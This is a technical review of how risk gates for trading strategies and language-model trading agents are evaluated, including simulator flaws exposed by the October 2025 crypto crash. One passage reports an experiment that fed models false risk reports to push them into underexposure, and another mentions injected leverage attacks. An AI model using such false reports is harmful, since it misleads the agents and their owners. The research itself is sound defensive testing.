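The default cap on one position is 35%. Suppose the strategy's proposed positions are 80% in Bitcoin, 40% in Ether and 10% in the S&P 500, and $G$ is 100%. The gate reduces the Bitcoin and Ether positions to 35% each and leaves the S&P 500 position at 10%. Total exposure falls from 130% to 80%, and the mix changes from twice as much Bitcoin as Ether to equal amounts of each.

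The gate also blocks decisions made with too little confidence. It has a limit on turnover, or how much of the account the strategy trades in one step, but according to the TradeArena documentation, the gate only reports a breach of this limit and does not stop the trade. The documentation for version 0.2.0 also lists a kill switch that forces the account to reduce its positions after a deep drawdown. The repository's description from around the time of the paper does not mention this switch, so the results below probably do not include it.

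After the gate, the simulator applies a delay, a volume cap and a price-bar cost formula like those described earlier, and adds a commission. An account cannot spend more cash than it has and, unless short selling is enabled, cannot sell more than it holds. Orders can therefore be partly filled or rejected.

The cash limit still gives the account without a gate some protection, because it prevents the leveraged positions that made the unprotected account in the SAE test so dangerous. The comparison here is therefore between a position cap and a cash limit.

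### 120 synthetic markets

The synthetic markets ranged from low to crisis-level volatility and included rising and falling trends. Some had price jumps or unusually frequent extreme returns. The strategy traded each market once with the gate and once without it.

| Measure | Average change with the gate | 95% interval | Markets in which the gate did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | −4.5 points | −5.9 to −3.0 | 22.5% |
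| Maximum drawdown | 1.5 points smaller | 1.1 to 1.9 | 80% |
| Fill rate | +20.0 points | 18.8 to 21.2 | 100% |
| Rejected orders | −38.2 | −40.5 to −35.8 | 100% |

The gate reduced return by three percentage points for each point of drawdown it avoided. That is a poor trade for most owners, but these markets were unusually favorable to the strategy, and a cap mostly cuts winning positions when a strategy is nearly always right. In a related set of 30 synthetic runs, the strategy returned 41% with the gate and 47% without it, with maximum drawdowns of only 2.5% and 3.0%, respectively.

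Xue also varied the cap in three synthetic runs. With caps of 20%, 35% and 50%, the average returns were 24%, 42% and 46%, and the Sharpe ratios were 7.1, 7.7 and 7.9. The Sharpe ratio was highest, at 7.95, with no gate. On real prices the same strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. The synthetic runs therefore show how much the gate reduces performance when the strategy works, but little about whether it helps when the strategy fails.

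The clearest effect is the drop in rejected orders. A rejected order doesn't lose money by itself, but it leaves the account with different holdings from those the strategy specified. Without the gate, the strategy probably placed orders for more than the account could pay for, so the cash available at the time determined which ones went through.

### Five years of real prices

The historical test used daily prices of the S&P 500, Bitcoin and Ether from May 2021 to May 2026, with one decision a week. The account with the gate appeared to do better on every measure. It returned 13.6% with a maximum drawdown of 36.6%, while the account without the gate returned 7.5% with a maximum drawdown of 51.0%. It also had fewer rejected orders, 62 compared with 221.

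Smaller positions could again explain part of this improvement. The gate reduced volatility by 24% and drawdown by 28%, so simply cutting position size might have achieved most of it. Xue does not include an account with matched exposure.

The same history split into two-year windows gives a much less favourable picture:

| Window | Return with gate | Return without | Drawdown with gate | Drawdown without |
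|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | −15.9% | −35.1% | 36.6% | 51.0% |
| 2022–2024 | 15.1% | 43.9% | 25.3% | 29.3% |
| 2023–2025 | 34.7% | 53.6% | 27.4% | 26.8% |
| 2024–2026 | 2.1% | 39.5% | 19.6% | 15.6% |
| Average | 9.0% | 25.5% | 27.2% | 30.7% |

The drawdowns in the first window are identical to those for the full five years, so the five-year drawdown comparison reflects only one slump and nothing from the three later years. The gated account's return advantage also came from the first window. The five-year totals imply that after May 2023 the account with the gate gained about 35%, while the account without it gained about 66%.

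A researcher who tested only 2021–2023 would report that the gate reduced drawdown by 14 points and raised return by 19 points, while one who tested only 2024–2026 would report that it lowered return by 37 points and made drawdown worse. Both would have used the same gate, strategy and simulator, and much of the difference between their findings would come from the direction of the market.

The larger drawdowns in the last two windows are more surprising than the lower returns. Smaller positions alone cannot explain them. If an account multiplies every position by the same factor $k$ between 0 and 1, and costs shrink in proportion, its growth in each period satisfies

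$$\log(1 + k r_t) \ge k \log(1 + r_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the return of the full-size account. Adding this up over any stretch in which the full-size account falls shows that the scaled account falls less. A uniform cut can therefore never deepen the maximum drawdown.

So the gate must have changed what the account held, or when. The cap alters the mix of assets, as in the example above, and affects which orders the simulator fills. In the last two windows, the fill rates were 88% and 85% with the gate and 45% and 59% without it. The ungated account may often have failed to buy what the strategy wanted, and sometimes that would have been lucky. A log of holdings at each step would show which explanation is right.

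### Why four windows are not four tests

Neighbouring windows share a year, so a crash in late 2022, for example, falls in both of the first two windows. The average over the windows counts each of the three middle years twice and the first and last years once.

A simple model shows how much information this leaves. Let $x_1, \dots, x_5$ be the gate's effect on return in each of the five years, and suppose that these effects are independent, have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and add up within a window. The average over the four windows is

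$$\frac{x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 + 2x_4 + x_5}{4},$$

which has variance $\frac{14}{16}\sigma^2 = 0.875\,\sigma^2$. Four separate two-year windows would give an average with variance $0.5\,\sigma^2$. Since one window has variance $2\sigma^2$, the four overlapping windows are worth $2/0.875 \approx 2.3$ independent ones. Five years contain only two and a half separate two-year periods, so the overlap adds almost nothing.

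The same problem is well known in research on predicting stock returns. *Long-Horizon Predictability* (Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson, 2018) found that overlapping long-horizon returns help only marginally, and that the usual corrections for overlap had greatly overstated the statistical significance of many results.

Overlapping windows can still show that a result depends on the period, as they do here, but they cannot support a precise estimate of the average effect. More history would help, as would other assets that do not all crash together. Bitcoin and Ether usually rise and fall at the same time, so even the three assets in this test are less varied than they seem.

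### The gate compared with the fill assumptions

Xue also ran the gated strategy through the five-year history with nearly perfect fills, which raised the return from 13.6% to 96.5%. Removing the gate changed the return by only 6 points. However, removing the gate raised the drawdown by 14 points, while nearly perfect fills left it almost unchanged (36.5% instead of 36.6%).

| Account | Return | Maximum drawdown | Rejected orders |
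|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, realistic fills | 13.6% | 36.6% | 62 |
| No gate, realistic fills | 7.5% | 51.0% | 221 |
| Gate, ideal fills | 96.5% | 36.5% | 0 |

Measuring how much a gate reduces profit therefore requires accurate simulated fills, because an error in the simulator could easily be larger than the gate's effect. The table also lacks a fourth account, with ideal fills and no gate, which would show how much of the gate's apparent benefit exists only because of the simulator's rules for rejecting orders. Some of it may, since the simulator rejected more than three times as many orders without the gate.

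The "realistic" costs also call for some caution. One term in the cost formula adds a tenth of the bar's price range, so on a day when Ether's high and low are 5% apart, a buyer pays an extra 0.5%. The TradeArena documentation describes the default costs as stress settings and warns that daily bars cannot show the spread, the queue of waiting orders or the delay before a fill.

A later TradeArena results page compares the formula's cost estimates with the actual costs of 500 fills of a Bitcoin perpetual on Binance. The estimates were off by an average of 0.032% of the price with the default settings and 0.009% with settings fitted to market data. The actual cost was below 0.017% in nine out of ten cases, so the defaults mostly overestimated it. This is a small sample from one very liquid contract, and large orders in a falling market would cost more. The comparison suggests that the true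 five-year return could be well above 13.6%, but it doesn't show how far above.

### Recorded prices and saved replies

The strategy in these tests is a fixed formula, so rerunning it costs almost nothing. With a language model, saved replies fit only the account that produced them, even though reusing them would save the cost of new calls. Reusing recorded prices is reasonable if the agent is too small to move the market. Simulated markets whose traders respond to the agent's orders can test that assumption.

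Suppose a model with 10,000 dollars in cash orders 80% of it put into Bitcoin. Without the gate, the account buys 8,000 dollars' worth; with a 35% cap, it buys 3,500. Bitcoin then falls by 10%, leaving the ungated account with 9,200 dollars, 78% of it in Bitcoin, and the gated account with 9,650 dollars, 33% of it in Bitcoin. If the model in the ungated run now orders "40% in Bitcoin", it sells about half of its losing position, but the same order in the gated account would buy more. The model might never have given that order if its input had shown the smaller loss and a report that the gate had cut its last order.

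TradeArena reuses a saved reply when it finds a match and otherwise calls the model. This allows a fair comparison between runs with and without a gate only if a match requires the whole prompt to be identical, including the account and any reports from the gate.

*AStockArena* replayed twelve models' saved decisions after an audit removed trades with gaps in their reasoning or records. Every other trade kept its original time and target size, as far as the replay account allowed. The average return across the models rose by 7.7 percentage points. Removing the same number of purchases and sales at random raised it by about 4.9 points, and the gain from the audit lay within the range of the random results. Most of the gain could therefore have come from trading less. The replay also assumes that each model would have made the same later trades even without the removed ones, which the paper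 acknowledges was not tested.

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how quickly such an assumption can fail with coding agents. The experiment stopped agents partway through a task, rebuilt their exact situation and let a different model continue. After an early switch, the next action differed from the recorded one in 74% to 77% of cases, and only 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded steps still applied. A risk gate may cause less divergence, because trimming an order is a smaller disturbance than changing the model.

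The design of that experiment would work well for testing a gate. As a control, Gonuguntla also let the original model continue from the same point. Its next action differed in 6% to 35% of cases, even at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. A trading version would stop the run at the first order the gate would change, then continue several times with the change and several times without it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) recommends this approach for agent failures in general, which is to change one step, let the agent redo every later decision, and repeat this often enough to estimate a range of outcomes.

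### How models react to reports from the gate

A gate can affect a language model by changing the account and by reporting its actions to the model. Xue studied the effect of these reports by running five language models on the same three assets for 52 weekly decisions, with the gate always on. In the "true" condition, each prompt included recent figures on cut and blocked decisions, broken limits, rejected orders and slippage. The "placebo" prompts had the same fields with invented values, and the "hidden" prompts had no report.

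The gap in the table below is the total change the gate made to the requested weights, averaged over the last part of the run. A gap of 0.5 means the changes added up to half the account.

| Model | Return: true | Return: placebo | Return: hidden | Gap: true | Gap: placebo | Gap: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −23.2% | −30.6% | −31.2% | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8% | −20.9% | −24.6% | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
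| Kimi K2.5 | −12.5% | −27.4% | −30.6% | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| GLM-5 | −30.6% | −30.5% | −29.4% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −16.9% | −27.4% | −26.6% | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

When the reports were true, four of the five models proposed weights closer to what the gate would allow. Three had their best return in this condition and Gemini had its worst, though every run lost money.

The differences in return are hard to trust because the table has only one run per cell. Another table in the paper lists Gemini's return with true reports as −19.9% instead of −30.8%, without explanation. If that is a second run of the same test, chance alone can change the result by about 11 percentage points, which is more than the difference between Gemini's true and placebo results.

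Several different runs also had nearly the same results. GPT-5.5 with placebo reports, Kimi with hidden reports and GLM-5 with true or placebo reports all lost about 30.5% and had drawdowns of about 38%. These models' requests probably exceeded the cap so often that the gate reduced them all to similar portfolios. When a gate intervenes this often, the account's results depend more on the gate than on the model.

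With true reports, the gate intervened at every step in the first quarter of the run but at only 69% to 77% of steps in the last quarter, which Xue interprets as the models learning from the reports. But the models also became more cautious with placebo reports or none, which weakens this interpretation. Total requested exposure fell during the run by an average of 0.48 times the account with true reports, 0.55 with placebo reports and 0.44 with none, perhaps because the models could see that they were losing money.

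The crisis tests support the same conclusion. Four models traded 51 stocks through a fall in technology shares in 2022 and the regional bank crisis of 2023, with the dates removed from their prompts. The gate made the fewest changes when the reports were true, but the returns were no better. Gemini accounted for nearly all of the reduction in changes in the 2022 test.

None of this suggests that a model responds to a gate by asking for ever larger positions, which was an open question after the SAE test. It does mean that the effect of a gate on a language model has two parts:

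$$M_{\text{gate, report}} - M_{\text{no gate}} = \underbrace{(M_{\text{gate, hidden}} - M_{\text{no gate}})}_{\text{changed orders}} + \underbrace{(M_{\text{gate, report}} - M_{\text{gate, hidden}})}_{\text{changed behaviour}}$$

The five-model experiment measures only the second part, since it has no runs without the gate. In a smaller test, Xue switched the gate on and off for two unnamed models that received reports. With the gate on, one model's drawdown fell from 40.0% to 38.3%, but its loss grew from 16.6% to 30.6%. The other model's drawdown fell from 31.7% to 27.7%, while its loss grew from 8.9% to 10.3%. Each cell again had only one run, which is too few to tell whether the gate, the reports or chance caused the larger losses.

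Because models react to reports, someone could manipulate them with false ones. In a final test, GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude received reports of severe problems that their accounts did not have. Late in the run, all three asked for less exposure than they had with true reports, by 0.04, 0.14 and 0.10 times the account respectively. GPT-5.5 and Claude each lost about 9 points more, while Gemini did slightly better. The shifts are small for single runs, but they show that a position cap, which only limits how much an agent can hold, doesn't protect against false reports that lead it to hold too little.

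## The crypto crash of October 2025 and what price bars leave out

The replays described so far treat an exchange as recorded prices plus a cost formula, which is a reasonable approximation on most days. But on the evening of 10 October 2025, crypto exchanges forcibly closed leveraged positions on a record scale, closed some traders' profitable positions too, and left customers unable to move money or send orders. Almost none of this appears in 15-minute price bars. The three-month SAE test included the crash but recorded no liquidations, even in the account without a safety layer.

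### Seventy minutes on a Friday evening

At 20:50 UTC, President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Bitcoin fell 14.5%, from that day's high of $122,574 to $104,783, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*. Several smaller coins fell by 40% to 60% before partly recovering, according to the *TRV Risk Monitor* (2026) from ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator.

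Most of the timestamps below come from Binance, the largest crypto exchange. Deep News' *Binance* (2025) reproduces the exchange's first statement, and AMBCrypto summarizes its later review. CoinGecko gives the time of the worst minute. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) covers Hyperliquid, a partly decentralized exchange with public records.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:50 | Tariff announcement |
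| 21:15 | Exchanges liquidate $3.21 billion of positions in one minute |
| 21:16–21:21 | Hyperliquid forcibly closes profitable positions |
| 21:18–21:51 | Transfers between account types slow down on Binance |
| 21:20–21:21 | Prices reach their low |
| 21:36–22:15 | Binance's reference prices for three collateral tokens go wrong |

The worst minute, Hyperliquid's forced closures, the start of the transfer problems and the lowest prices all fall within one 15-minute bar, from 21:15 to 21:30. A replay has only four prices and a volume for that period.

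The usual figure for forced liquidations that day is $19 billion, which is the value of the closed positions, not the money their owners lost. ESMA considers it an underestimate and mentions analysts' figures of $30 billion to $40 billion. Amberdata's *How $3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds* counts $9.89 billion over 14 hours, 70% of it within 40 minutes.

The estimates differ so much because exchanges publish little. According to tianpan.co, Hyperliquid co-founder Jeff Yan complained that Binance's data feed reports at most one liquidation per second and so captured only about 5% of liquidations. Yan runs a competitor, and outsiders cannot easily check his figure because Binance no longer offers its files of individual liquidations for any date. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), a study of seven crypto crashes, therefore had to infer liquidations within each day from their effects, such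 as changes in open interest (the total value of open contracts).

Open interest in perpetual futures fell from $217 billion to $123 billion in a day, according to CoinDesk figures in cryptonewz (2025). Part of that drop came from lower prices and from traders who closed positions themselves. Researchers have no public list of individual Binance liquidations to check a simulator against.

### Margin tiers, shortfalls and auto-deleveraging

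The percentage that an exchange requires as maintenance margin usually rises with the size of the position, in tiers. For a position worth $N$, in a tier with rate $m$ and a fixed deduction $A$,

$$\text{maintenance margin} = N \cdot m - A.$$

The deduction keeps the required margin from jumping at the border between tiers, as in an income tax with brackets. Suppose the rate is 0.5% up to 50,000 dollars and 1% above that. The deduction in the higher tier is then 250 dollars. A position of 50,000 dollars needs a margin of 250 dollars under either tier's formula, and one of 100,000 dollars needs 1,000 − 250 = 750 dollars.

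Price bars do not contain these tiers, but a simulator can load them from a file. Borjigin and colleagues use this formula and allow for an official table for each contract. Without one, their simulator uses a placeholder that they call conservative. They list verified tiers as future work, so the reported run may have used the placeholder.

Liquidation can also fail. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who puts up 1,000 dollars for a long position of 10,000 dollars. The exchange plans to sell once the price has fallen 9%, when the trader has 100 dollars left. If the price drops 12% before the sale goes through, the account is 200 dollars short. The exchange covers such shortfalls from its insurance fund, which it builds up partly from the money left over after successful liquidations.

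When an exchange's insurance fund cannot cover the losses on liquidated positions, the exchange closes the positions of traders on the winning side, which is called auto-deleveraging. Most exchanges rank these traders by their profit times their leverage and close the highest-ranked positions first. Chitra counts $2.1 billion of positions that Hyperliquid closed this way within 12 minutes, and calculates that Hyperliquid took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more in profits than it needed to cover the shortfall. Binance also used auto-deleveraging that night, according to *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning*.

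A winning position is often one half of a hedge. A market maker who owns Bitcoin and has shorted the same amount in perpetual futures loses nothing when the price falls. If the exchange closes the short, the market maker is left with the falling Bitcoin. BitMEX, another exchange, reported that the crash hurt market makers more than retail traders (Jaupi, *Crypto Derivatives Market Reset After Oct. 10 Crash*).

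Price bars and funding rates cannot reproduce auto-deleveraging, because an agent's place in the queue depends on every other trader's position. This affects paired comparisons because higher leverage moves a position up the queue. Suppose an agent shorts Bitcoin before the crash with a leverage of 5 in one account, while a gate limits it to 1 in the other. The exchange will close the ungated short much sooner. The ungated account then misses further profit if the price keeps falling, but may benefit from the forced exit if the price rebounds. A simulator without auto-deleveraging lets both accounts keep their shorts.

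Even Hyperliquid's public records leave gaps. In the first wave of forced closures that *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* analyzes, exchange records show $176.9 million of closed positions. The study could use only $153.9 million because its data on accounts before the event did not cover every user.

The insurance fund is easier to approximate for a small account. A simulator can set a negative balance to zero, which assumes that someone else pays the rest. Leaving the balance negative overstates the trader's loss. Price bars do not show whether the fund has run out.

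### Which price triggers a liquidation

Binance decides when to liquidate positions using a mark price, which leaves out or discounts abnormal trades. During the crash, Binance's Bitcoin perpetual traded as much as 5.1% below spot, a record according to K33's *Leverage cleared, what's next?* (2025). The low of an ordinary price bar can therefore be several percent below the mark price, and a simulator that checks for liquidation at that low may close positions that the exchange would have left open.

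Borjigin and colleagues list three kinds of Binance data: candlesticks, funding history and contract details. They do not mention historical mark prices. Binance displays mark prices in separate candlestick charts, so a better replay could probably add them.

A mark price doesn't help if the exchange misprices the collateral. USDe is a token designed to stay at one dollar by combining crypto holdings with short perpetual futures. *Synthetic Stablecoins and Financial Stability* (2026), a Liberty Street Economics post by New York Fed economists, describes how USDe fell to $0.65 on Binance while holding its value elsewhere. Two other tokens, WBETH and BNSOL, fell 80% to 90% below the coins they represent, according to Galaxy's *Crypto’s Most Violent Flash Crash Yet*. Galaxy has a financial interest in both Binance and Hyperliquid.

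Binance valued customers' collateral at its own market prices. A customer with 10,000 USDe, at $1 each, behind a $30,000 position had a leverage of 3. When the price fell to $0.65, the collateral was worth $6,500 and the leverage was 4.6, even if the value of the position had not changed. A gate that checks leverage only when an order arrives would have approved this position and missed the later increase. Accounts that pool all their collateral are especially exposed because they depend on their weakest assets in a crisis, as FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* explains.

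ESMA reports that some analysts believe attackers deliberately pushed down the tokens' prices on Binance. Binance denies that the mispricing caused the crash and points out that the market reached its low about 15 minutes before the worst of the mispricing. The timing supports Binance's account of the initial fall. But Galaxy concludes that the mispricing then deepened the liquidations, and Binance acknowledged that it had contributed to some of them. Binance paid affected customers $283 million within days and had offered customers and businesses around $600 million by January, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026).

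Binance also added the tokens' redemption prices to its reference indices and set a soft minimum for USDe, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025). It now values wrapped tokens such as WBETH by the amount of the underlying coin they represent, according to Oramas's *Binance Pays $283M to Users After Temporary Depeg* (2025). Galaxy objects that this replaces one risk with another, because the exchange will overvalue the collateral if a token's issuer fails.

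These changes came in the middle of the SAE test period. An accurate replay of September to December would need different collateral rules before and after the crash, and an agent trading today would face the later rules.

### Failed orders and an empty order book

According to Binance, its matching engines and its connection for automated traders worked normally throughout. However, delayed transfers between accounts kept some customers from adding margin in time. ESMA cites users of major exchanges who could not close or hedge positions because of slowdowns and outages. Seton Hall University's *The $20 Billion Crypto Meltdown* mentions reports of frozen order books and stop-loss problems at Binance, Coinbase and Robinhood. Both accounts can be true, because orders can fail to reach a matching engine that is working normally.

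The price bars continue through such an outage because other people are still trading, so a simulator will fill the agent's orders as usual. This is a particular problem for testing a safety layer, since a kill switch needs the same connection to cancel orders and close positions. Researchers can at least test the effect by discarding every message the agent and the gate send between, say, 21:15 and 21:45.

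Price bars also don't show how few orders were waiting in the book. tianpan.co reports that market depth fell by 98%, from $1.2 million to $27,000, but doesn't name the market. A daily measurement can miss such a drop. CFi.CN's *10/10闪崩一年后 比特币和以太币流动性已重建* (2026) reports that Bitcoin order books on the main exchanges held about $11.7 million within 1% of the price on 7 October 2026, roughly 75% more than on the day of the crash. That implies about $6.7 million for the crash day, which is very unlikely to reflect its worst minutes.

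In smaller markets, buy orders almost ran out. The token ATOM briefly fell from $4 to $0.001 on Binance. Binance said such prices occurred because the only orders left for sellers to trade against were old limit orders, some from 2019.

Trading volume was high during the crash, which can make a cost formula underestimate the cost of trading. In Xue's formula for price bars, a tenfold rise in volume cuts the charge for order size by 90%, even though the order book may be nearly empty. A separate charge for the bar's price range offsets part of that cut. Borjigin and colleagues made slippage depend only on order size, so the same order would cost the same percentage at 21:20 on 10 October as on a quiet Sunday.

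### One price bar, several outcomes

A simulator's rules for liquidation can change the result of a paired comparison even when the price data are perfect. Suppose an account with 10,000 dollars buys 1,000 units of a perpetual at a price of 100, for a leverage of 10. There are no fees or funding payments, the mark price equals the traded price, and the margin tiers are those in the example above. With $q$ for the number of units, $p_0$ for the entry price and $C$ for the capital, the liquidation price is

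$$p_{\text{liq}} = \frac{q\,p_0 - C - A}{q\,(1-m)} = \frac{100{,}000 - 10{,}000 - 250}{1{,}000 \times 0.99} = 90.66.$$

At 90, the equity is zero, which *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* calls the bankruptcy price. If the exchange sells below 90, there is a shortfall.

A second account has the same capital, but a gate caps its leverage at 3, so it buys 300 units. Its liquidation price is about 67. The next bar opens at 100, reaches a high of 102 and a low of 88, and closes at 95.

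| Rule in the simulator | Without gate | With gate | Benefit of gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check only at the close | 5,000 | 8,500 | 3,500 |
| Check at the low, sell at 90.66 | 657 | 8,500 | 7,843 |
| Check at the low, sell at 88 | 0 | 8,500 | 8,500 |

In the last row, the insurance fund or other traders cover a shortfall of 2,000 dollars. In the row above it, the exchange may keep the remaining 657 dollars.

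If the price returns to 100 in the next bar, both accounts are back at 10,000 dollars under the check at the close, as if the gate had made no difference. Under the check at the low, the ungated account has already lost nearly everything and cannot gain from the recovery.

The long position here hits its liquidation price whether the high or the low came first, but the sequence matters once the agent has another order waiting. Suppose both accounts have an order to sell everything at 101. If the high came first, the ungated account sells at a profit before the crash and ends with 11,000 dollars. If the low came first, the exchange liquidates the ungated account and leaves it with at most 657 dollars. The gated account ends with 10,300 dollars either way, because it survives the fall and can still sell at 101 afterwards. Since the bar does not show which came first, it cannot show whether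 the gate cost the account 700 dollars or saved it more than 9,600.

Shorter bars reduce this uncertainty, but even a one-minute bar would have contained billions of dollars of liquidations in the worst minute of the crash. When only longer bars are available, researchers can test both possible sequences and report the range of results.

Checking at the low is not always more accurate either. If the contract traded 5.1% below spot when it reached 88, and the mark price equaled spot, the mark price was 92.7. That is above the liquidation price, so the ungated account would have survived.

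### Stop-loss orders at ideal prices

A stop-loss typically becomes a market order once the price reaches its trigger, and then fills at whatever price is available. Many simple simulators fill it exactly at the trigger price, which is a good approximation only when prices move in small steps.

Suppose the gate in the example also adds a stop-loss at 96. If the order fills at 96, the gated account has 8,800 dollars, 300 more than if it had held the position to the close. If the nearest buyers are at 90 by the time the order arrives, the account has only 7,000 dollars, 1,500 less than without the stop-loss. Simulating the fill at the trigger price therefore makes a harmful control look useful.

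In the SAE experiment, the version with conventional fixed limits had a stop-loss, but the published description of the three SAE versions does not mention one. Borjigin and colleagues do not say what price their simulator used to fill stop-loss orders. If it used the trigger price, the fixed limits would look too good compared with both the unprotected account and SAE.

### No liquidations in the SAE replay

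The October crash has become a common stress test for trading systems. For example, *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) calls it an "acid test" for its trading model. In the SAE replay, the crash's most violent 40 minutes take up only three of about 8,736 bars.

One possible reason for the lack of liquidations is that the simulator ignored price moves within each bar. Borjigin and colleagues define their price series by closing prices and compare the account's margin with the requirement once per step. They don't say which price this check uses, but it is most likely the close. If so, the price could have crossed a position's liquidation level at 21:20 and recovered by 21:30 without triggering a liquidation in the simulator.

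Zero may also be correct. With a maintenance rate of 1% and no deduction, a long position bought at Bitcoin's high that day would have needed leverage of about 6.5 to be liquidated at the low. The paper's one example of an aggressive request has leverage of 5 and uses half of the available size. An account that traded like this could have held Bitcoin through the crash. It could also have been short or had no position.

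The 46% drawdown is consistent with this. An account that puts all its capital behind a long position with 5x leverage is liquidated only after losing about 96% of that capital. The account's steady average loss was enough to produce a 46% drawdown even without the crash.

The 1% CVaR also limits the possible loss in any one bar. It covers roughly the worst 87 bars, which lost 0.4025% on average, or about 35% in total. If the figures describe a single combined account, the unprotected account cannot have lost more than about 35% between one close and the next, so it did not lose all its capital in one bar, at least on the simulator's prices.

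The inserted attacks make a count of zero harder to believe. Without a safety layer, every attack got through, including requests for more leverage than the policy allowed. A long position with a leverage of 20 is liquidated after a fall of about 4%, and Bitcoin was down about 10% by 21:20. A single such position held through that fall would have made the count nonzero. But the paper doesn't give the size or timing of the attacks.

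The replay therefore provides no evidence that SAE prevents liquidations, because the account without it was not liquidated. The same problem affects the search for SAE's settings. Borjigin and colleagues mention that candidates could be required to keep the probability of liquidation below a limit, but every candidate meets that condition in a simulator that never liquidates an account. A log of each account's position, equity and leverage between 20:45 and 22:15 on 10 October would show whether any account came close to liquidation, and other researchers could use it to repeat the check with mark prices or bar lows.

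### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

A paired comparison removes some of a simulator's errors. If $\varepsilon$ is the error in each account's result and $d$ is the true difference between the accounts, the measured difference is

$$\hat{d} = d + (\varepsilon_{\text{gate}} - \varepsilon_{\text{no gate}}).$$

The errors cancel when they are the same for both accounts. On quiet days when the gate changes nothing, both accounts hold the same position, so a wrong fee or funding payment affects them equally. Errors can also cancel when the positions differ. If both accounts hold 10,000 USDe as collateral, its fall to $0.65 costs each $3,500, and leaving out that loss does not change the difference between them unless the fall pushes one into liquidation.

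Some errors grow in proportion to the position. They distort the dollar difference between the two accounts' losses but not the percentage by which the gate reduces losses. For example, if the simulator understates the loss in both accounts by a tenth, a gate that halves the loss will still appear to halve it.

Liquidations and failed orders follow neither pattern, because they can ruin one account without affecting the other. The likely direction of each error is listed below.

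| What the simulator leaves out | Account it usually favors | Measured benefit of gate |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidations inside a bar | Without gate | Too small |
| Higher cost of large orders in an empty book | Without gate | Too small |
| Stop-loss fills below the trigger price | With gate, if it uses stop-losses | Too large |
| Outages that block protective orders | With gate | Too large |
| Auto-deleveraging of winning shorts | Depends on the later price | Either |

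For an agent with highly leveraged long positions, leaving out liquidations is probably the largest of these errors, so a simple replay may well understate how much a leverage cap helps in a crash. For a safety layer that relies on stop-losses or a kill switch, the replay could easily overstate the benefit.

Researchers can estimate both effects without order-level data by rerunning the crash under harsher rules. They could check liquidations at the mark price's low, fill stop-losses at the bar's low, and block all orders for half an hour. These reruns still assume the agent's own trades do not move the market, which is least realistic when the order book is nearly empty.

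## ABIDES and other simulated markets that respond to orders

In a replay, prices follow the recording whatever the agent does. Simulated markets such as ABIDES replace the recording with artificial traders, so the agent's orders change the prices that follow. Researchers can then measure how much a safety layer reduces the price changes the agent causes. However, a simulated market can look very realistic and still respond incorrectly to a new trader.

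### What a fixed recording leaves out

Suppose an agent buys all the Bitcoin on offer within 0.5% of the current price. On a real exchange, some sellers then raise their prices, and some traders buy because the price is rising. A replay of historical data leaves out these reactions, even if it charges the agent for its own price impact.

The recording also has no place for the agent in the queue of waiting orders. The recorded trades were all between other traders, so the simulator needs a rule to decide which of them would have filled the agent's orders.

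### When does a waiting order fill?

The simplest rules use only the price. More detailed ones estimate how many shares are ahead of the agent's order and subtract later trades and cancellations.

| Rule | The order fills when | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | The price reaches the order's limit | Optimistic, because it ignores the orders ahead |
| Trade-through | The price moves past the limit | Pessimistic, because some orders fill just before the price turns |
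| Queue, cancellations ahead | Trades reach the agent, assuming all cancelled orders were in front | Optimistic |
| Queue, cancellations behind | Trades reach the agent, assuming all cancelled orders were at the back | Pessimistic |

For example, an agent offers to buy 100 shares at $50.00, with 500 shares ahead of it in the queue. Orders for another 500 shares then join behind it. Traders cancel orders for 400 shares, 300 shares trade at $50.00, and the price rises. Under the touch rule the agent's order fills, and under the trade-through rule it doesn't. If all the cancelled orders were ahead of the agent, only 100 shares remained in front and its order fills. If they were all behind, 200 shares are still in front when the price rises. If half were ahead, the agent reaches the front of the queue just as trading at $50.00 stops, so its order doesn't fill.

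The touch rule adds too many fills, and most of the extra ones are profitable, because the doubtful cases are those in which the price touched the limit and then rose. When the price keeps falling, the order fills under every rule and the agent immediately has a loss. Even the trade-through rule can overstate fills if the agent's order is larger than the volume that traded.

Order-level data show which orders traders cancelled, so the simulator no longer needs to estimate cancellations. But queue rules differ between exchanges, and *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) warns that a trading program trained and tested on one exchange's messages can overfit to them. The same review notes that a program with a low average cost may still be unacceptable if it occasionally fails to complete an order that reduces risk. Gates such as SAE tighten an agent's slippage tolerance,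 which makes its orders less likely to fill, so testing them in a simulator that fills every order would miss these failures.

Speed also affects orders meant to trade immediately. Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, studied four American stocks and found that the fastest traders react to a change in the order book in about 29 microseconds. About a quarter of all events followed the previous one in less time than that, too quickly to be a reaction to it. Many of these events probably come from traders racing to act on the same signal, and those who lose the race find that the price is no longer available. A simulator that spaces events more evenly fills too many orders. A language model takes far longer than 29 microseconds to reply, so it would lose nearly every such race.

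### The square-root rule for market impact

Large traders usually split a big order into many small ones. The price change from the first piece to the last follows a simple rule fairly well:

$$I = Y\,\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}$$

Here $Q$ is the total size of the order, $V$ is the market's daily volume, $\sigma$ is the daily volatility and $Y$ is a constant. With $Y = 1$ and a daily volatility of 3%, an order for 1% of daily volume moves the price by $3\% \times \sqrt{0.01} = 0.3\%$. An order for 4% of daily volume moves it by 0.6%, so an order four times as large has only twice the impact.

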